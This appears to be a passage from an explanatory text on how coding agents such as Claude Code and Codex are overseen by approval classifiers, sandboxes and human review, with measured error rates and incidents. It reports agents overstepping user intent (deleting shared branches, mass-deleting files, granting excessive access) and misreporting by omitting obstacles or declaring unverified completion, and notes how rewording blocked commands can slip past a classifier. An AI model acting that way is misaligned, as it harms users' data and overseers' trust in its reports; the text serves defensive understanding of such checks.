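Users of Claude Code and Codex used to choose between approving many commands themselves and letting the agent run without asking. Both tools now also let a second model approve commands, and this model receives the user's request.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of agent actions. Tools that only read or search run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can usually undo them with version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands that the user's rules do not allow, goes to a classifier. Very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, do not apply in auto mode.

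The classifier is a language model that answers in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block the action when in doubt. If the first answer is to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions in employees' sessions. The second comes from only 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate for both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used those 52 actions to tune the first stage, and new cases may be harder.

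In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its commands. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and including that text worsened the results on the 52 actions. But the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or guessed it.

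After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in the user. Even three attempts can be too many if the agent only rewords the same command. If each version had an independent 17% chance of passing the check, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three passed. For commands that destroy data, a second attempt should therefore do something different rather than reword the first.

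Codex relies more on isolation. It works in a sandbox where it can read files but change only those in certain folders, and by default it has no network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent that steps in only when Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. Without the reviewer, Codex would have asked the user about the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

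The high approval rate means few interruptions, but it does not show that the approvals were right. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far. It does not check actions inside the sandbox, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. If the log directory is in a folder that Codex may change, the `-mtime 30` version runs without a review. The sandbox limits how far damage can spread, but the files inside it still need a backup.

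An outside test of Claude Code's auto mode gave much worse results, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich wrote 128 scenarios about cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing build files. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked (115 of 142) and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed (22 of 111).

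The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, and people can disagree about what a vague request permits. Another model labelled the actions, with some human checking. The count may include edits that never reach the classifier. Even so, the gap between 17% and 81% is a good reason for a team to test an approval system on its own kind of work.

### What people catch

Asking a person for approval works badly when the requests come too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a prepared environment. In each session, one of the approval requests contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared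 after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. Its data from real use agrees with the test result but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, and the two groups may have worked on different things.

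Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most commands are fine, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but they still suggest that people read a plan more closely than a shell command that comes after dozens of others. An agent's software should therefore ask for approval only for the few commands that can do lasting damage, and describe the consequences in ordinary words.

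Some users avoid approval requests by setting permanent rules that are far too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. Rules that forbid actions are safer. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules apply in every Claude Code mode, including the one that skips approval requests. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when it makes major changes to production systems.

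### Checks that would have applied

In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared Git server. In an example adapted from the log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the server, selects some by a pattern in their names and deletes them, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

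A trial run would not have helped there, because the commands did exactly what the agent intended. The request didn't specify which branches to delete, so the agent should have shown the user the list and asked. A rule against `git push --delete` would have helped, but it would have missed `git push origin :name`, which also deletes a branch. Protecting important branches on the server prevents either command from deleting them. Saving each branch's name and latest commit beforehand would have made the deletion easy to reverse for as long as the server kept the commits.

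The agent that deleted 48,000 files by mishandling Windows junctions needed a different check. Checking only the text of a delete command, or the path it names, would miss a junction deeper inside the target folder that leads somewhere else. The software has to find each file's true location in the file system and refuse to delete any file outside the intended folder.

Sebastien Guillemot lost his files because the test of the deletion code could reach his real home directory. Running the test in a container without access to that directory would have prevented the loss. With a recent backup that the agent could not change, he would have lost only the time needed to copy the files back, instead of a week's work.

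Anthropic also describes cases in which auto mode stopped the agent in time. In one, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. A linter would accept the command for that role, but anyone who compares it with the request can see that it grants more access than the user asked for.

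### When the agent reports that it has finished

Agents often skip the last step of the procedure, checking the final state. In the simulated company, the shell-only agents fully solved about half of the tasks. Mak and colleagues had a model sort the failures by cause. For agents with a shell, the most common cause was declaring the task complete without verifying it.

An agent may also know about a problem and leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

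Such an omission can matter even for the log script. Suppose the disk with the logs is not connected, so the directory does not exist. The agent creates an empty one, runs the script, gets exit status zero and reports that no old logs remain in the directory. The report is true, but the old logs are still on the disconnected disk.

The agent's software should therefore check the result itself, preferably in a way that cannot repeat the script's mistake. A check that also used `-mtime 30` would find nothing wrong. This one lists the three oldest logs that remain, with their dates:

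```
find -H "${LOG_DIR:?}" -type f -name '*.log' -printf '%T+ %p\n' | sort | head -n 3
```

After the faulty version runs, the list still shows the old backlog. Because of `-H`, it also shows the logs behind a symbolic link, which the otherwise correct script misses. An empty list is suspicious on a machine that writes logs every day, and would lead someone to discover the missing disk.

To find files the script deleted by mistake, someone has to compare the files before and after the run, as in `trial.sh`, because the list cannot show them. If the software also moves the selected logs to a holding folder for a week instead of deleting them immediately, someone can restore them during that time.
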